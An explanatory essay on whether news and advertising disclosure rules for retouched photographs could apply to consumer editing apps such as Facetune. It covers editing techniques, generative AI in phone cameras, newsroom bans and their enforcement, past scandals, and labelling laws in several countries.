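# Undisclosed AI retouching of photographs: whether the disclosure rules of news and advertising can apply to consumer editing apps

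## What retouching, generative editing and disclosure mean

Retouching means changing how a person or thing looks in an existing photograph, by any tool. It once took a darkroom or professional software, and a lot of practice. *Delete a background?* (Hajela, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes it as now about as easy as a tap on a phone. Viewers mostly get no sign that the picture has been changed. News organisations reject altered photographs, and some countries require a notice on advertisements that show retouched bodies, but nobody wrote either rule for a private person's holiday pictures. Should anyone tell viewers of such pictures about the changes, and if so, who, and in what form?

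### Facetune

The everyday name for the practice, "facetuning", comes from the app Facetune. Its maker, the Israeli company Lightricks, says in *What is Facetune?* that the word has become shorthand for almost any kind of photo enhancement.

Lightricks, which makes Facetune, says it was founded in 2013. Facetune's own history dates the app's first release to 2014, but the iPhone version was out by 11 March 2013, when The Next Web published *Facetune for iOS is an intuitive, easy way to touch up portrait photos* (2013). The app then cost $1.99 and already led the paid chart in the App Store's photo and video category. Several of the developers were doctoral candidates in computer vision at the Hebrew University who wanted to turn methods from academic papers into something anyone could use. The first version had tools for whitening, smoothing, reshaping, patching, toning and blurring. The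 Next Web's reviewer used them on a demonstration photo to remove a man's lip piercing, cover his acne and thin his cheeks. Another early review, in Creative Bloq, recommended the Reshape tool for noses and jawlines. So for over thirteen years people have been able to change a jaw on a phone without anyone noticing and without generative AI.

The present app, formerly Facetune2, keeps these tools and adds many that depend on generative AI. Facetune advertises changes of clothes and hairstyle, new backgrounds, artificial smiles and professional headshots made from selfies. It also offers editors for dating profiles, passport photos and property listings, where viewers may base decisions on the pictures. A version with fewer tools now runs in a web browser. Users can also type or speak a request instead of using the tools. *Meet your new AI personal assistant*, by Facetune's copywriter Tally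 Moran, gives sample requests, including one for a slightly wider smile and one for slightly bigger eyes.

Facetune's claimed total of more than 295 million downloads is a poor measure of how many people use it. The monthly figures that Lightricks reports for Facetune and two sister apps combined are more useful. Together the apps have over 15 million users, who export over 60 million files, or about four each, according to the company.

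According to *Facetune*, a short description of the app by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the person editing has a slider for the strength of each effect and a button that switches between before and after. Only the editor sees that comparison. eSafety adds that the saved file can be shared anywhere an ordinary image can, and that the average user cannot perceive some of the retouches.

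### One portrait, six edits

Suppose a friend photographs a woman on a street with a phone. Before she posts the portrait, she brightens it, removes a pimple, smooths her skin, narrows her jaw, slims her waist and removes a passer-by from the background. Facetune has a tool for each of these edits. The tool names below come from the App Store's *Facetune* listing, except Patch, which comes from Facetune's retouching page. The methods described are the usual ones for these edits, and the code written by Lightricks, Facetune's developer, may differ.

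| Edit | Facetune tool | What the software usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the picture | Light Effects | Changes pixel values by a rule and leaves positions alone |
| Remove the pimple | Patch | Covers the spot with a copy of nearby skin |
| Smooth the skin | Smooth | Averages neighbouring pixels |
| Narrow the jaw | Reshape | Shifts pixels inward |
| Slim the waist | Reshape | Shifts pixels inward |
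| Remove the passer-by | Vanish | Fills the gap with content the camera did not record there |

**Adjusting tones.** A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. A simple brightening tool applies the same rule to every number. If the rule turns 100 into 130, it does so wherever 100 occurs, on the woman's cheek and on the pavement. The tool can erase some detail, because two different pale tones may both end up at 255, but it cannot move objects or add new ones.

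Smoothing and warping rework what is already in the frame. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This removes pores and fine lines, which are small differences between neighbouring pixels. A well-made tool avoids averaging across strong edges, so the eyelids stay sharp. To remove a pimple with Patch, the user marks the spot and then a clean area of skin, and the software copies the clean skin over the spot.

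Narrowing a jaw or a waist is a matter of geometry. For each position *p* in the new picture, the software fetches the colour from a slightly shifted position in the old one:

$$I_{new}(p) = I_{old}(p + d(p))$$

Here *d(p)* is the shift, which is largest near the middle of the brush and falls to zero at its rim. If the shift moves the outline of the waist inward by ten pixels, the wall behind her has to stretch by ten pixels to cover the space. This is why clumsy body edits bend door frames, and why Facetune's *Best 6 Body Editing Apps (2025)* lists background protection as one mark of a good app. The edit changes the outline of the body using only colours from the original photograph.

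**Generating new content.** The passer-by poses a different problem because the camera never recorded the street behind him. In a generative edit, an AI model trained on a very large number of pictures fills the gap. Many such models use diffusion. The software starts with random noise in the gap, and the model removes the noise in one or more steps, guided by the surrounding pixels and any text prompt. The result is a plausible piece of street, but it may lack a doorway that was actually there. Facetune's *Best 5 Object Remover Apps To Remove Objects From Photos (2025)* describes Vanish in these general terms, as a tool that analyses the area around the object and fills the space to match. A model can also regenerate the whole frame, including the face. Facetune's *AI Selfie Generator* takes an uploaded photo and either a preset style or the user's own prompt, and returns a transformed picture.

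These operations overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Older software can also fill the gap left by a person removed from a street scene, by copying texture from elsewhere in the same photograph. No AI model creates anything in that case, but the viewer is just as wrong about who was standing there. The word "AI" on a button doesn't reliably show which operation is being used. Facetune applies it to body reshaping, where a model may only locate the waist before ordinary warping moves it. A typed prompt isn't a reliable sign either. *Creative edit suggestions*, a help page for one of Adobe's photo tools, describes prompts that can simply change light and colour. These technical differences also don't determine how much an edit matters to a viewer. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts AI systems from its marking duty to the extent that they assist with "standard editing" or do not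 substantially alter the input or its meaning.

### AI inside the camera

The woman's portrait was already a processed picture before she edited it. A phone contains an image signal processor, hardware that turns raw sensor readings into a photo by removing noise, balancing colours, sharpening and so on. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, distinguishes conventional processing steps, which often change colours and tones but are not designed to create content, from AI modules trained to produce pictures that look sharp and realistic, which can invent detail. The risk is greatest in digital zoom and night photography, where the sensor captures the least information.

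The researchers say that most inventions of this sort are harmless, such as a crisper edge or a bit of texture. But in their examples, the letters GQB on a licence plate became 608, "mail" in a line of distant text became "mall", a brown eye turned green, and a QR code that worked in the dark original stopped working after software brightened it. The researchers picked some of these cases by hand. Because phone makers do not publish the intermediate images, they also tested research models on mostly public data instead of testing phones on sale. The examples therefore show that this kind of software can make such errors, but not how often phones make them.

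Phones on sale do use such models, and their makers advertise it. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a diffusion model that runs on the phone and rebuilds distant subjects at high zoom. Google says that beyond 30x, the newer Pixel 11 Pro uses generative AI to reconstruct the image with new pixels. Android Authority found that the Pixel 10 version made a passenger jet look something like a child's drawing, with one engine detached from the wing. It also reported Google's assurance that the model does not process people. If so, the model would not alter the woman's face, though it might alter a distant shop sign behind her.

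Automatic processing has sometimes altered faces. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that new iPhones in 2018 smoothed their users' skin automatically, which Apple later called a bug and reversed. In Koskie's other cases, platforms made the changes after the user had finished. TikTok applied a beauty filter to some Android users' posts in 2021 without asking them, and YouTube used AI tools to sharpen and clean up some videos in 2025 without telling their creators. Such changes complicate any duty to disclose, because people can only report changes they know about, and "the original" may mean the saved file or an earlier stage inside the camera that they never saw.

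### Retouched and wholly synthetic pictures

All six edits to the portrait start from a photograph, whereas a wholly synthetic image does not, even when it shows a real person. The picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat that fooled many people in March 2023 was wholly synthetic.

Facetune sells both retouching and generative editing. Its headshot feature used to apply filters to existing photos. Moran explains in *Studio Headshots* that the new version asks for at least ten selfies and trains on them for 30 to 40 minutes. The training uses low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a large image model so that it can reproduce one particular face. The model then generates four new pictures at a time. They look like studio photographs of the user, but they weren't taken with a camera, so there is no unedited original.

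Facetune's *Top AI Face Apps In 2026* also separates the two, advising readers to choose an app by whether they want to perfect a real photo or create something new. Public worry about AI images has centred on invented ones. Undisclosed retouching is harder to think about because the picture is mostly true. If a woman is photographed on a street and an app uses AI to alter the pavement behind her, a "made with AI" label is technically defensible because of the pavement, but it would mislead people about whether she really stood there in those clothes.

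### Four remedies

People who call for transparency about edited photographs may be asking for any of four different things.

One form of disclosure is a label, a notice that every viewer can see without any tool, but it has room for very little information. "Edited" on the portrait would be accurate, but the viewer couldn't tell whether the woman had brightened the picture or slimmed her waist. Facetune already puts what it calls a watermark on some pictures, and offers subscribers exports without it. The watermark is the app's branding and discloses the editing only incidentally.

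A machine-readable mark is a signal in the file that software can read but a viewer cannot see. It may be signed metadata or a watermark, which here means a hidden pattern in the pixels. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* announces one form of signed metadata, Content Credentials, for that phone's camera app. A mark can carry much more detail than a label. In earlier work, Punnappurath and colleagues proposed that the camera store a map of which pixels its AI might have invented. But the viewer learns nothing from a mark until an app or platform reads it and displays the result. Embedding a mark and informing the viewer are therefore separate steps, and different companies may take or neglect each one.

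Giving access to the original goes further, because the viewer can then see what changed. The plain way to do it is to keep both files. Masud and colleagues propose something more compact for changes made inside the camera. At the moment of capture the phone briefly holds two versions, one from before the AI step and one from after it. A small neural network learns to predict the difference between them for that one image, and the phone saves the network, all 180 KB of it, in the photo's metadata. Anyone with the file can later run the network on the finished picture and subtract the predicted difference:

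$$\text{recovered image} = \text{finished image} - \text{predicted difference}$$

The result closely approximates the earlier version. How much the saved network helps depends on the task. The researchers compared it with a far larger model that had only the finished picture to work from, and scored both by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness in decibels (higher is better). On zoomed natural images the two nearly tied, at 33.0 for the saved network and 32.3 for the larger model. On brightened night pictures the saved network reached 36.3 and the larger model only 23.0, with roughly twenty times the squared error. The larger model did worse because many dark originals of different brightness could have produced the same bright picture, and only a record from the time of capture can show which one did. The method still needs work before it could go into a product. Fitting the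 network took about three seconds on a desktop graphics processor, the team did not run it on a phone, and they left it to others to protect the metadata against tampering.

If a photo of a licence plate is used in a legal dispute, people would plainly want access to the original. But the woman removed the pimple from the portrait so that strangers would not see it. Giving them the original would undo that edit, while a label would not.

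The remaining remedy is to forbid the edit. Viewers can then rely on the rule and don't need to be told about each picture. This works only if someone can reject a photograph before it is published, or at least withdraw it afterwards, as the Associated Press and other news agencies did in March 2024 with a family picture of the Princess of Wales released by Kensington Palace. A newspaper's picture desk can do this, but the woman posting her own portrait has no such editor.

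## How news organisations treat altered photographs

News organisations mostly forbid misleading edits, even if they are disclosed. If a photographer removes a bystander from a street scene, the agency will refuse the picture even with "edited" in the caption. News organisations use labels more narrowly, for pictures that nobody should mistake for a record of an event. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* gave an example from the August 2023 guidance of the Associated Press (AP), under which a piece of AI art could run if it was itself the subject of a story and the caption clearly labelled it.

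World Press Photo, the Amsterdam foundation that runs the best-known contest for press photographers, treats staging more leniently than retouching. It lets a photographer direct the subject of a portrait if the caption discloses the directions. But removing a mole from the subject's face is unacceptable even if the caption discloses it, according to the foundation's *What counts as manipulation*.

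Photojournalists in different countries seem to agree that news and documentary pictures should not have content added or removed. In a survey of news organisations, reposted as *The Integrity of The Image High School Photography* (2025), no respondent accepted either practice. The finding is based on a limited number of responses, but those from Russia and India described much the same policy.

### The written rules

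The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, tells members not to manipulate images in any way that "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". An older NPPA statement, preserved in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, treated altering editorial content "in any degree" as a breach. The later wording leaves some room for harmless changes, but photographers have to guess what a viewer will conclude. None of the code's nine rules, as reproduced on the CUNY journalism school's page *Photo Ethics*, mentions generative AI. Visual journalism teachers at the University of Georgia consider the code broad enough to forbid generative imagery, but they want news organisations to state their position explicitly and where the public can find it.

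As AP moved to digital processing in 1990, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, told staff never to change the content of a picture. His memo, printed in Nieman Reports, still allowed them to crop it, adjust its tones, and lighten or darken parts of the frame ("dodging" and "burning"), as printers had done in the darkroom. AP's *Telling the Story* similarly lets video editors correct colour and sound as long as they do not obscure or remove content. AP's photographers may not even correct red eye, which Getty allows, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*.

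AP staff may not use generative AI to add or remove elements of a photo. Barrett derived this ban from AP's existing rule against altering any elements of its photos. AP revised its AI guidelines in July 2026, but the permitted uses that MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists, such as translation, transcription and headlines, all concern research and text.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* forbids journalists to alter images beyond the "methods normally used" to prepare them for editorial use. They can be dismissed for an action that adds to or detracts from the reality of an image. In May 2024, the document did not mention generative AI, but using it to fill a gap in a photograph with an invented street would plainly break the rule. Other edits are harder to judge because the methods photographers normally use change with their software.

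World Press Photo publishes the most detailed rules. Under them, the woman could brighten her portrait as long as she did not wash out anything significant. Removing the pimple would disqualify the picture, because the contest specifically bans removing physical marks from a body. So would narrowing the jaw and slimming the waist, which are distortions, and removing the passer-by. Smoothing the skin isn't on the contest's list of examples, but it would probably fail too because it erases detail that the camera recorded. The rules would therefore probably exclude five of the six edits, of which only the passer-by's removal would normally need generative AI.

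The World Press Photo contest allows limited use of some AI tools: noise reduction, automatic adjustment of levels and colours, and software that selects an object for local adjustment. Using generative fill or AI enlarging leads to automatic disqualification. The ban on AI enlarging applies even when the purpose is only to sharpen the picture, because the model adds information that the camera did not capture. World Press Photo's *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023) records that the foundation had considered allowing generative images in its Open Format category but reversed that decision after objections.

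The 2026 contest accepts phone pictures only if the photographer used the standard mode, according to Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*. This rules out portrait mode and HDR, which combines exposures to keep detail in bright and dark areas. Dewis, a photographer, points out that these limits exclude a good deal of honest photography. The restriction also can't remove all processing, because a phone in standard mode still runs its image signal processor.

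### Four cases from 1982 to 2006

For its February 1982 cover, National Geographic used a computer to move two of the pyramids of Giza closer together so that a horizontal photograph would fit the vertical page. When the change became known, the editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended it as no different from moving the photographer a few feet to one side. The magazine later called it a mistake.

In June 1994, Time and Newsweek both ran the police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star charged with murder, on their covers in the same week. Time's version was visibly much darker because an illustrator, Matt Mahurin, had altered it, and critics accused the magazine of making a Black defendant look more sinister. Time's managing editor, James Gaines, denied any racial intent in a letter to readers. Time had disclosed the alteration, but the disclosure failed because it was on the contents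 page, and Gaines accepted that readers could not immediately tell they were looking at a photo-illustration.

In March 2003 Brian Walski, who was covering the invasion of Iraq for the Los Angeles Times, combined two frames of a British soldier and a crowd of civilians near Basra to improve the composition. An employee of the Hartford Courant, which also ran the picture, noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted combining the frames, and the Los Angeles Times fired him. The Signal's *We've been here before* still cites his dismissal as a warning.

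In August 2006 Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, sent Reuters an altered picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike, with extra smoke above the buildings. Bloggers noticed repeated shapes in the smoke, a sign that someone had copied one patch of the picture over another. Reuters then found a second altered photograph, of an Israeli jet with added flares, and took all 920 of Hajj's pictures off sale. The agency immediately stopped working with Hajj, who had been a freelancer there for more than ten years, according to The Blog Herald's *Reuters Issues Guidelines on Photoshop Use*. It also put a senior editor, Stephen Crisp, in charge of the photo operation involved.

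Repetition gave both photographs away. A generative edit need not leave that clue.

After the Hajj affair, Reuters barred photographers from using the airbrush, brush and paint tools, automatic levels, and sharpening of selected areas, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*. The article also reported that Adobe professionals would train editors in Photoshop. A list of banned tools is easy to follow but goes out of date. It also restricts tools that can be harmless, such as automatic levels, which World Press Photo now allows within limits.

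### The objection that every photograph is edited

News photographs have always involved choices. The photographer picks the moment and the lens, an editor picks one frame out of many, and somebody crops and tones it. World Press Photo accepts that framing, selection and editing shape a picture. If those choices are legitimate, there needs to be a reason why moving a pyramid in a photograph is not. Garrett had a point, because a photographer standing somewhere else could have recorded the pyramids closer together.

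But a photographer who walks to another spot has to accept everything else visible from there, including a wall that blocks the view. Someone who moves the pyramids on a screen can create a view that doesn't exist from any spot. Cropping also differs from removal, because viewers know that a photograph leaves out whatever lay beyond its edges. They don't expect anything to be missing inside the frame, so if an editor removes a passer-by from the middle of a street, they will believe the street was empty there.

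A rule against adding or removing objects works well for changes to content and less well for changes to tone. Time darkened the photograph on its Simpson cover but moved nothing in it, so the rule would have allowed it. A tight crop can also mislead more than removing a pimple, for instance by making a dozen protesters look like a crowd. World Press Photo excludes a picture if its analysts find altered content, but refers doubtful colour and contrast changes to the jury, which decides whether they are significant. That division is sensible, though it makes the rule on tone depend on the jury's judgement. The French news agency AFP covers both kinds of change by banning editing that gives a "misleading or false picture of events", as The Conversation reports.

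### The Princess of Wales photograph

On 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children, and credited it to Prince William. The princess had been out of public view since abdominal surgery in January, so newspapers badly wanted the picture, and news agencies sent it to clients around the world.

People soon noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve was missing near the cuff and that the zip on her mother's jacket did not line up. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, later told the BBC that the agencies had asked the palace for the original and received no reply. That evening AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty withdrew the picture with a "kill notice", which tells clients to stop using an image and remove it from their systems.

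The next day the princess apologised on social media, explaining that she occasionally "experimented" with editing, Hajela reported. The palace declined to publish the unedited version. According to The Conversation, the withdrawal meant only that the photograph did not meet the agencies' editing standards. The agencies had not shown that the picture was a fake or that AI had made it.

Once the agencies had good reason to doubt the picture, the palace had to dispel the doubt, which it could not do without an original. The agencies never had to prove how much had changed, or whether the changes mattered to what the picture showed. This rule is much easier to apply than one that requires someone to measure the deception. It is also harsh, since the family may well have sat there just as the picture showed.

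But the agencies acted only after distributing the picture, and only because the editing was clumsy, so a neater edit of the same sleeve might still be in the archives. Reuters' standards require staff to name the source of a picture supplied by an outsider and not just call it a "handout". That tells readers who provided the photograph, but not what the provider did to it. Chetwynd said afterwards that AFP no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source. Hajela adds that easy editing apps can hinder newsrooms' efforts to identify altered pictures.

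### AI edits in newsrooms and official posts

News organisations sometimes alter photographs themselves. In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News showed a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, with a bare midriff that her clothes had covered in the original. Koskie notes that viewers were not told about the use of AI. Purcell exposed the change by posting the two versions together. Nine apologised and blamed an automated Photoshop feature that its staff had used while resizing the picture. Adobe replied that such a change would have required a person to intervene and approve it. On either account, Nine's staff either did not compare the result with the original before broadcast or did not act on the difference.

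Governments also publish pictures without going through a news agency. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had joined a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. It showed her sobbing. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had already posted a version in which Levy Armstrong's face was calm, so reporters could compare the two. A White House official responded to the criticism by writing that "the memes will continue". Embarrassment had led the palace to apologise, but the White House treated the alteration as a joke, and no picture editor could take down its post.

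AI "enhancement" can mislead people without anyone intending it. Later that month Senator Dick Durbin displayed a still from a video of federal agents and Alex Pretti, a nurse whom they shot dead in Minneapolis. AI software had sharpened the blurred frame and left one agent without a head. Durbin's office said staff had taken the image from the internet without realising it had been edited. The error is similar to the garbled licence plate that Masud and colleagues reported, but here the invented detail could affect the account of how a man died.

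The New York Times has tried to keep generative AI out of its pictures. In May 2026 it reminded freelancers not to submit material "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, according to an email that Harrison Dupré reviewed. In November it told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), this was because some features use AI in ways a photographer may not notice and can leave metadata that identifies the picture as AI-generated. Adobe's software adds this metadata automatically when someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and they can't turn it off.

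The Times's decision shows that a ban can conflict with a general disclosure rule. If a newsroom promises readers that it does not retouch, a mark that mentions AI looks like evidence of a broken promise, even if the photographer only removed some dust. An honest photographer therefore has a reason to avoid the software that discloses most. The guidance that Poynter (2025) describes rules out manipulating real people and events, but lets each newsroom decide whether to ban AI image-making or allow some of it with disclosure.

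### What makes the ban enforceable

A written code of ethics has little effect by itself. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the Society of Professional Journalists spent about a year revising its century-old code for the age of AI, and that the code is still voluntary and unenforceable. Enforcement comes from the organisations that buy, check and publish the pictures.

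News organisations have editors, and often more than one set of them checks a photograph. When a newspaper runs a picture from elsewhere, its own staff may spot an alteration that the first desk missed, as happened with Walski. When someone retouches her own portrait in an app, only her friends are likely to notice that her waist has changed. The friend who took the picture certainly could, but none of them controls whether it is published.

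An editor who doubts a photograph can ask for the original. World Press Photo's *Verification process* requires photographers whose work reaches the later rounds of its contest to supply the raw file, the camera's own record before conversion into an ordinary picture. If they have only a JPEG or a phone picture, they must send at least seven frames: the entry, three from before it and three from after. The neighbouring frames show what else was in the scene, and faking all of them consistently would be far more work than faking one. Two analysts then independently compare the files with the entry. Photographers who do not supply the files are eliminated, even if they did not manipulate the picture.

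World Press Photo has required contest entrants to supply their files since 2014, according to its *Why manipulation matters*. In the 2015 contest, it disqualified about a fifth of the pictures that had reached the second-to-last round. The photographers were professionals who knew the rules and that analysts would ask for their files, so a jury, let alone a casual viewer, probably could not have caught most of the problems by looking at the finished pictures. Cameras that sign photographs at capture may make some of this checking easier.

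The woman with the portrait may well have an original, since many phones keep one after an edit, but nobody has the right to ask for it. A newsroom can demand files in confidence and show the public only the approved picture, whereas showing her viewers the original would defeat the purpose of the edit. A trusted intermediary could perhaps check the original without revealing it, but it might have to do this for millions of pictures a month rather than for the final rounds of one contest.

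News organisations can use contracts and working agreements to apply their rules to people outside their staff. In a memo published in Poynter (2011), AP reminded freelancers and occasional contributors that its image rules also applied to them, after a freelancer had covered his own shadow with copied dust in a picture of children playing football. App users also accept terms from the app and the platform, and a company could use those terms to require disclosure. But the user would owe that duty to the company, and a person looking at the picture would have no obvious way to enforce it.

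News organisations punish even small edits severely. In January 2014 AP ended its relationship with Narciso Contreras, who had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph of a Syrian fighter. The fighter and the battle were real, but Colford, in *AP reacts to alteration of photo*, cited the agency's reputation as the reason for the decision. Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos* describes another photographer, whom AP dropped in 2004 for raising the water level in a picture. A photographer can lose a career over an edit that Facetune's users make with one finger. Such a penalty is tolerable in a profession that people enter by choice, knowing its rules, but it would be absurd for a holiday picture.

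The closest penalty for a private user is losing an account, and a platform that closed accounts over slimmed waists would soon have too few users. There is also little equivalent to the kill notice. An agency can reach its clients because it knows who they are and what it sent them. If the woman deletes her portrait, the people who have already saved it will never be told that it was altered.

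## How advertising rules treat retouched people and products

Suppose a jeweller pays the woman to post her edited portrait because she is wearing its earrings, which look just as they do in the shop. British rules would probably allow the post if she makes clear that it is an advertisement, since the picture doesn't mislead anyone about the earrings. Because she slimmed her waist, in Norway she would have to add a notice covering about 7% of the picture.

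Many countries ban advertisements that mislead buyers about a product, and retouching breaks that ban only if it affects what buyers think they will get. A few countries also require a label on advertisements that show retouched bodies, even if they are accurate about the product. The ban stops people from wasting money, while the label is meant to protect how viewers feel about their own bodies.

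### Retouching that exaggerates a product

In July 2011 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds to apply its codes, ruled against two L'Oréal magazine advertisements. One was for Teint Miracle, a Lancôme foundation, and showed the actress Julia Roberts; the other was for The Eraser, a Maybelline foundation, and showed the model Christy Turlington. Jo Swinson, a member of parliament, had complained that the retouched pictures did not represent what the products could do.

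L'Oréal admitted retouching Turlington's face. It had lightened her skin, reduced the shadows around her eyes, smoothed her lips and darkened her eyebrows, but it maintained that the picture still showed what the foundation could achieve. For Roberts, it sent the ASA red-carpet photographs to show that her skin was good without retouching. It did not send the original picture because her contract did not allow it to. The ASA upheld both complaints because L'Oréal had not shown that the retouched pictures avoided exaggerating the foundation's effect. Swinson did not have to prove that either picture was false. In the Roberts case, L'Oréal was in much the same position as Kensington Palace in 2024, when the palace did not release the original of an edited family photograph.

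The ASA accepts that advertisers flatter their models. In early 2012 it ruled on another L'Oréal picture, which showed the actress Rachel Weisz in an advertisement for an anti-wrinkle cream. It had no objection to soft lighting or to retouching in general, but it found that L'Oréal had made her complexion look substantially smoother and more even, which is the effect people buy such a cream for. Later that year, after a complaint from L'Oréal, it ruled against a Dior mascara advertisement in which the company had lengthened and filled in Natalie Portman's lashes.

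The same edit can be misleading in one advertisement and harmless in another. If the woman's portrait advertised foundation, smoothing her skin and removing the pimple would probably break the British rule, but slimming her waist would not. If it advertised a slimming tea, slimming her waist would be the problem. Removing the passer-by would not matter in either case, though it might if the portrait advertised a quiet hotel.

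In February 2021, the ASA ruled against Instagram stories for two fake tan brands, Skinny Tan and Tanologist, in which influencers had used beauty filters that changed how their skin looked. Since then, the ASA has held that people advertising cosmetics should not use a filter likely to exaggerate the product's effect, even if the story shows the filter's name. Instagram displayed those names at the top of the screen, which gave viewers some disclosure, but the ASA did not think it corrected the impression the picture gave.

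The American advertising industry's self-regulator, the National Advertising Division, reached a similar conclusion in December 2011. Procter & Gamble had advertised a CoverGirl mascara by claiming that it gave lashes twice the volume and showing a photograph of a model with thick lashes. The company disclosed in small print that it had enhanced the lashes after the shoot. Procter & Gamble withdrew the advertisement, and the Division commended it for doing so. The Division's director said at the time that an advertiser cannot use a photograph to show what a cosmetic does and then disclaim the result in a footnote. In both countries, then, a misleading product picture is still misleading if it carries a label. News organisations treat altered pictures much the same way.

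These rules apply whichever tool the advertiser used, and regulators have so far treated AI the same way. ASA's *Write a useful article helping marketers with tips for using AI* states that the British codes contain no rules specific to AI and that the existing ones apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin cites one ruling on AI pictures, against a company called Polyverse. The ruling established that an AI picture can break the code, but the complaint was about harmful or offensive content, so the case did not address how much an advertiser may improve a face with AI before the product claim becomes false.

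IP STARS, a trade publication for intellectual property lawyers, discusses a BBC investigation of fitness apps whose advertisements used AI-generated instructors. It advises that advertisers should be able to prove any result a picture implies. An AI-generated instructor has never done the exercises, so her stomach muscles are not evidence that the app works. In the United States, the unit that polices advertising to children has warned that it will strictly enforce its guidelines on AI, partly because children are less able to tell synthetic pictures from real ones, according to MediaPost's *Warning*.

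### Labels for altered bodies

The ban on misleading pictures does not cover most of what people object to in retouched advertising. A fashion brand can lengthen a model's legs in a picture of a handbag without misleading anyone about the handbag. Campaigners who worried about eating disorders and body image therefore wanted a different rule.

European law also pushed Norway towards a separate, health-based justification for its labelling rule, as the Ministry of Children and Families (2021) explained in *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)*, the bill that introduced the label. An EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which Norway also applies, largely fixes the rules that protect consumers' economic interests, and countries may not add stricter ones. They may still regulate advertising to protect health, but a label requirement restricts trade in services,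 so a government has to show that it serves a public interest, is suited to its aim and goes no further than necessary.

The ministry argued that the label met this test as one of several measures against *kroppspress*, the pressure to look a certain way, but conceded that the precise effect was unknown. That concession matters more for Norway's law than it would for the British rule, because a ban on exaggerated mascara pictures is justified if the pictures exaggerate, while a health label is justified only if there is some reason to think it helps. Experiments on viewers bear directly on whether it does.

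Israel passed the first law on retouched people in advertising in 2012, after a campaign by a fashion photographer and model agent. France followed in 2017, and in June 2023 it passed another law, on paid influencers. The table shows the influencer law as originally passed.

| Rule | Who must label | Which changes | Wording | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2012 | Those who publish advertisements with models | Retouching that makes a model look thinner | A clear warning over 7% of the picture | None |
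| France, 2017 | Advertisers using photographs of professional models | A figure made thinner or fuller | "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) | €37,500, or up to 30% of the cost of the advertisement |
| France, 2023 | Influencers posting paid content | A figure made thinner or fuller, or a changed face; also AI-generated faces and figures | "Images retouchées" (retouched images) or "Images virtuelles" (virtual images) | Up to a year in prison and €4,500 |
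| Norway, 2022 | Advertisers and anyone else who creates advertising | Any change to the shape, size or skin of a body | "Retusjert person reklame" (retouched person advertisement) over about 7% of the picture | Financial penalties set by the consumer authority |

Israel's law and the French law of 2017 are mainly about thinness, and both also regulate models' health or weight. The ministry noted that the French label did not apply to small changes such as altered hair or removed blemishes. If the woman's portrait were an advertisement and she were a professional model, that rule would require a label for the change to her waist and probably for nothing else. The influencer law would also require a label for the change to her jaw.

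Denmark has considered following Norway. A bill put before the Danish parliament in 2024 would have required traders to label advertising pictures and films in which a person's body shape, size or skin had been altered. The bill largely repeated proposals from 2022 and 2023 and would have taken effect on 1 July 2025. Danish law at the time had no such requirement, only general duties of good marketing practice.

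### What Norway's rule covers

Norway's rule has applied since 1 July 2022 and is the broadest of these. The Norwegian Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet) enforces it and has published a detailed guideline. Retouching or manipulation means any change made during or after the taking of a picture that alters the person's body shape, size or skin. The word "during" covers live filters, which alter a face before anyone presses the shutter button. "Body" includes the head and face.

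Advertisers must label a retouched picture however small the change, even if they only remove a single pimple. Adding a pimple also requires a label, because the rule covers changes that don't make the person more attractive. The authority's examples include a narrower jaw, longer legs, bigger lips, fuller hair, a deeper tan, digital make-up, and removed scars or moles.

Four of the woman's six edits, those to the pimple, skin, jaw and waist, would therefore require the label. Brightening the whole picture normally would not, although the authority may decide otherwise if it noticeably changes how the skin or body looks. Removing the passer-by would not require the label either, because the guideline exempts removing a person completely, as well as changes to buildings and scenery. World Press Photo would reject the picture for that removal, but the Norwegian rule is about body image, which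 the removal doesn't affect.

The rule is applied literally, sometimes with odd results. An advertiser may whiten teeth without a label, because teeth are not skin, but straightening them requires one. Changing hair colour is exempt, but adding volume requires a label. Removing crumbs or yogurt from a chin usually doesn't need a label, and neither does an obvious joke, on the theory that people don't compare their own bodies with caricatures.

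Anything done before the shot is also exempt, including make-up, lighting and cosmetic treatment. An advertisement needs a label if an editor enlarged the model's lips on a screen, but not if a surgeon enlarged them. This distinction is hard to defend if the purpose is to reduce body pressure, because both pictures show lips that most viewers could not have without paying a surgeon. It makes more sense as a rule about accuracy, since the model who had surgery really looks like the picture. Norway therefore justifies the label by its effect on viewers but applies it according to whether the picture matches the person, which an official can at least check.

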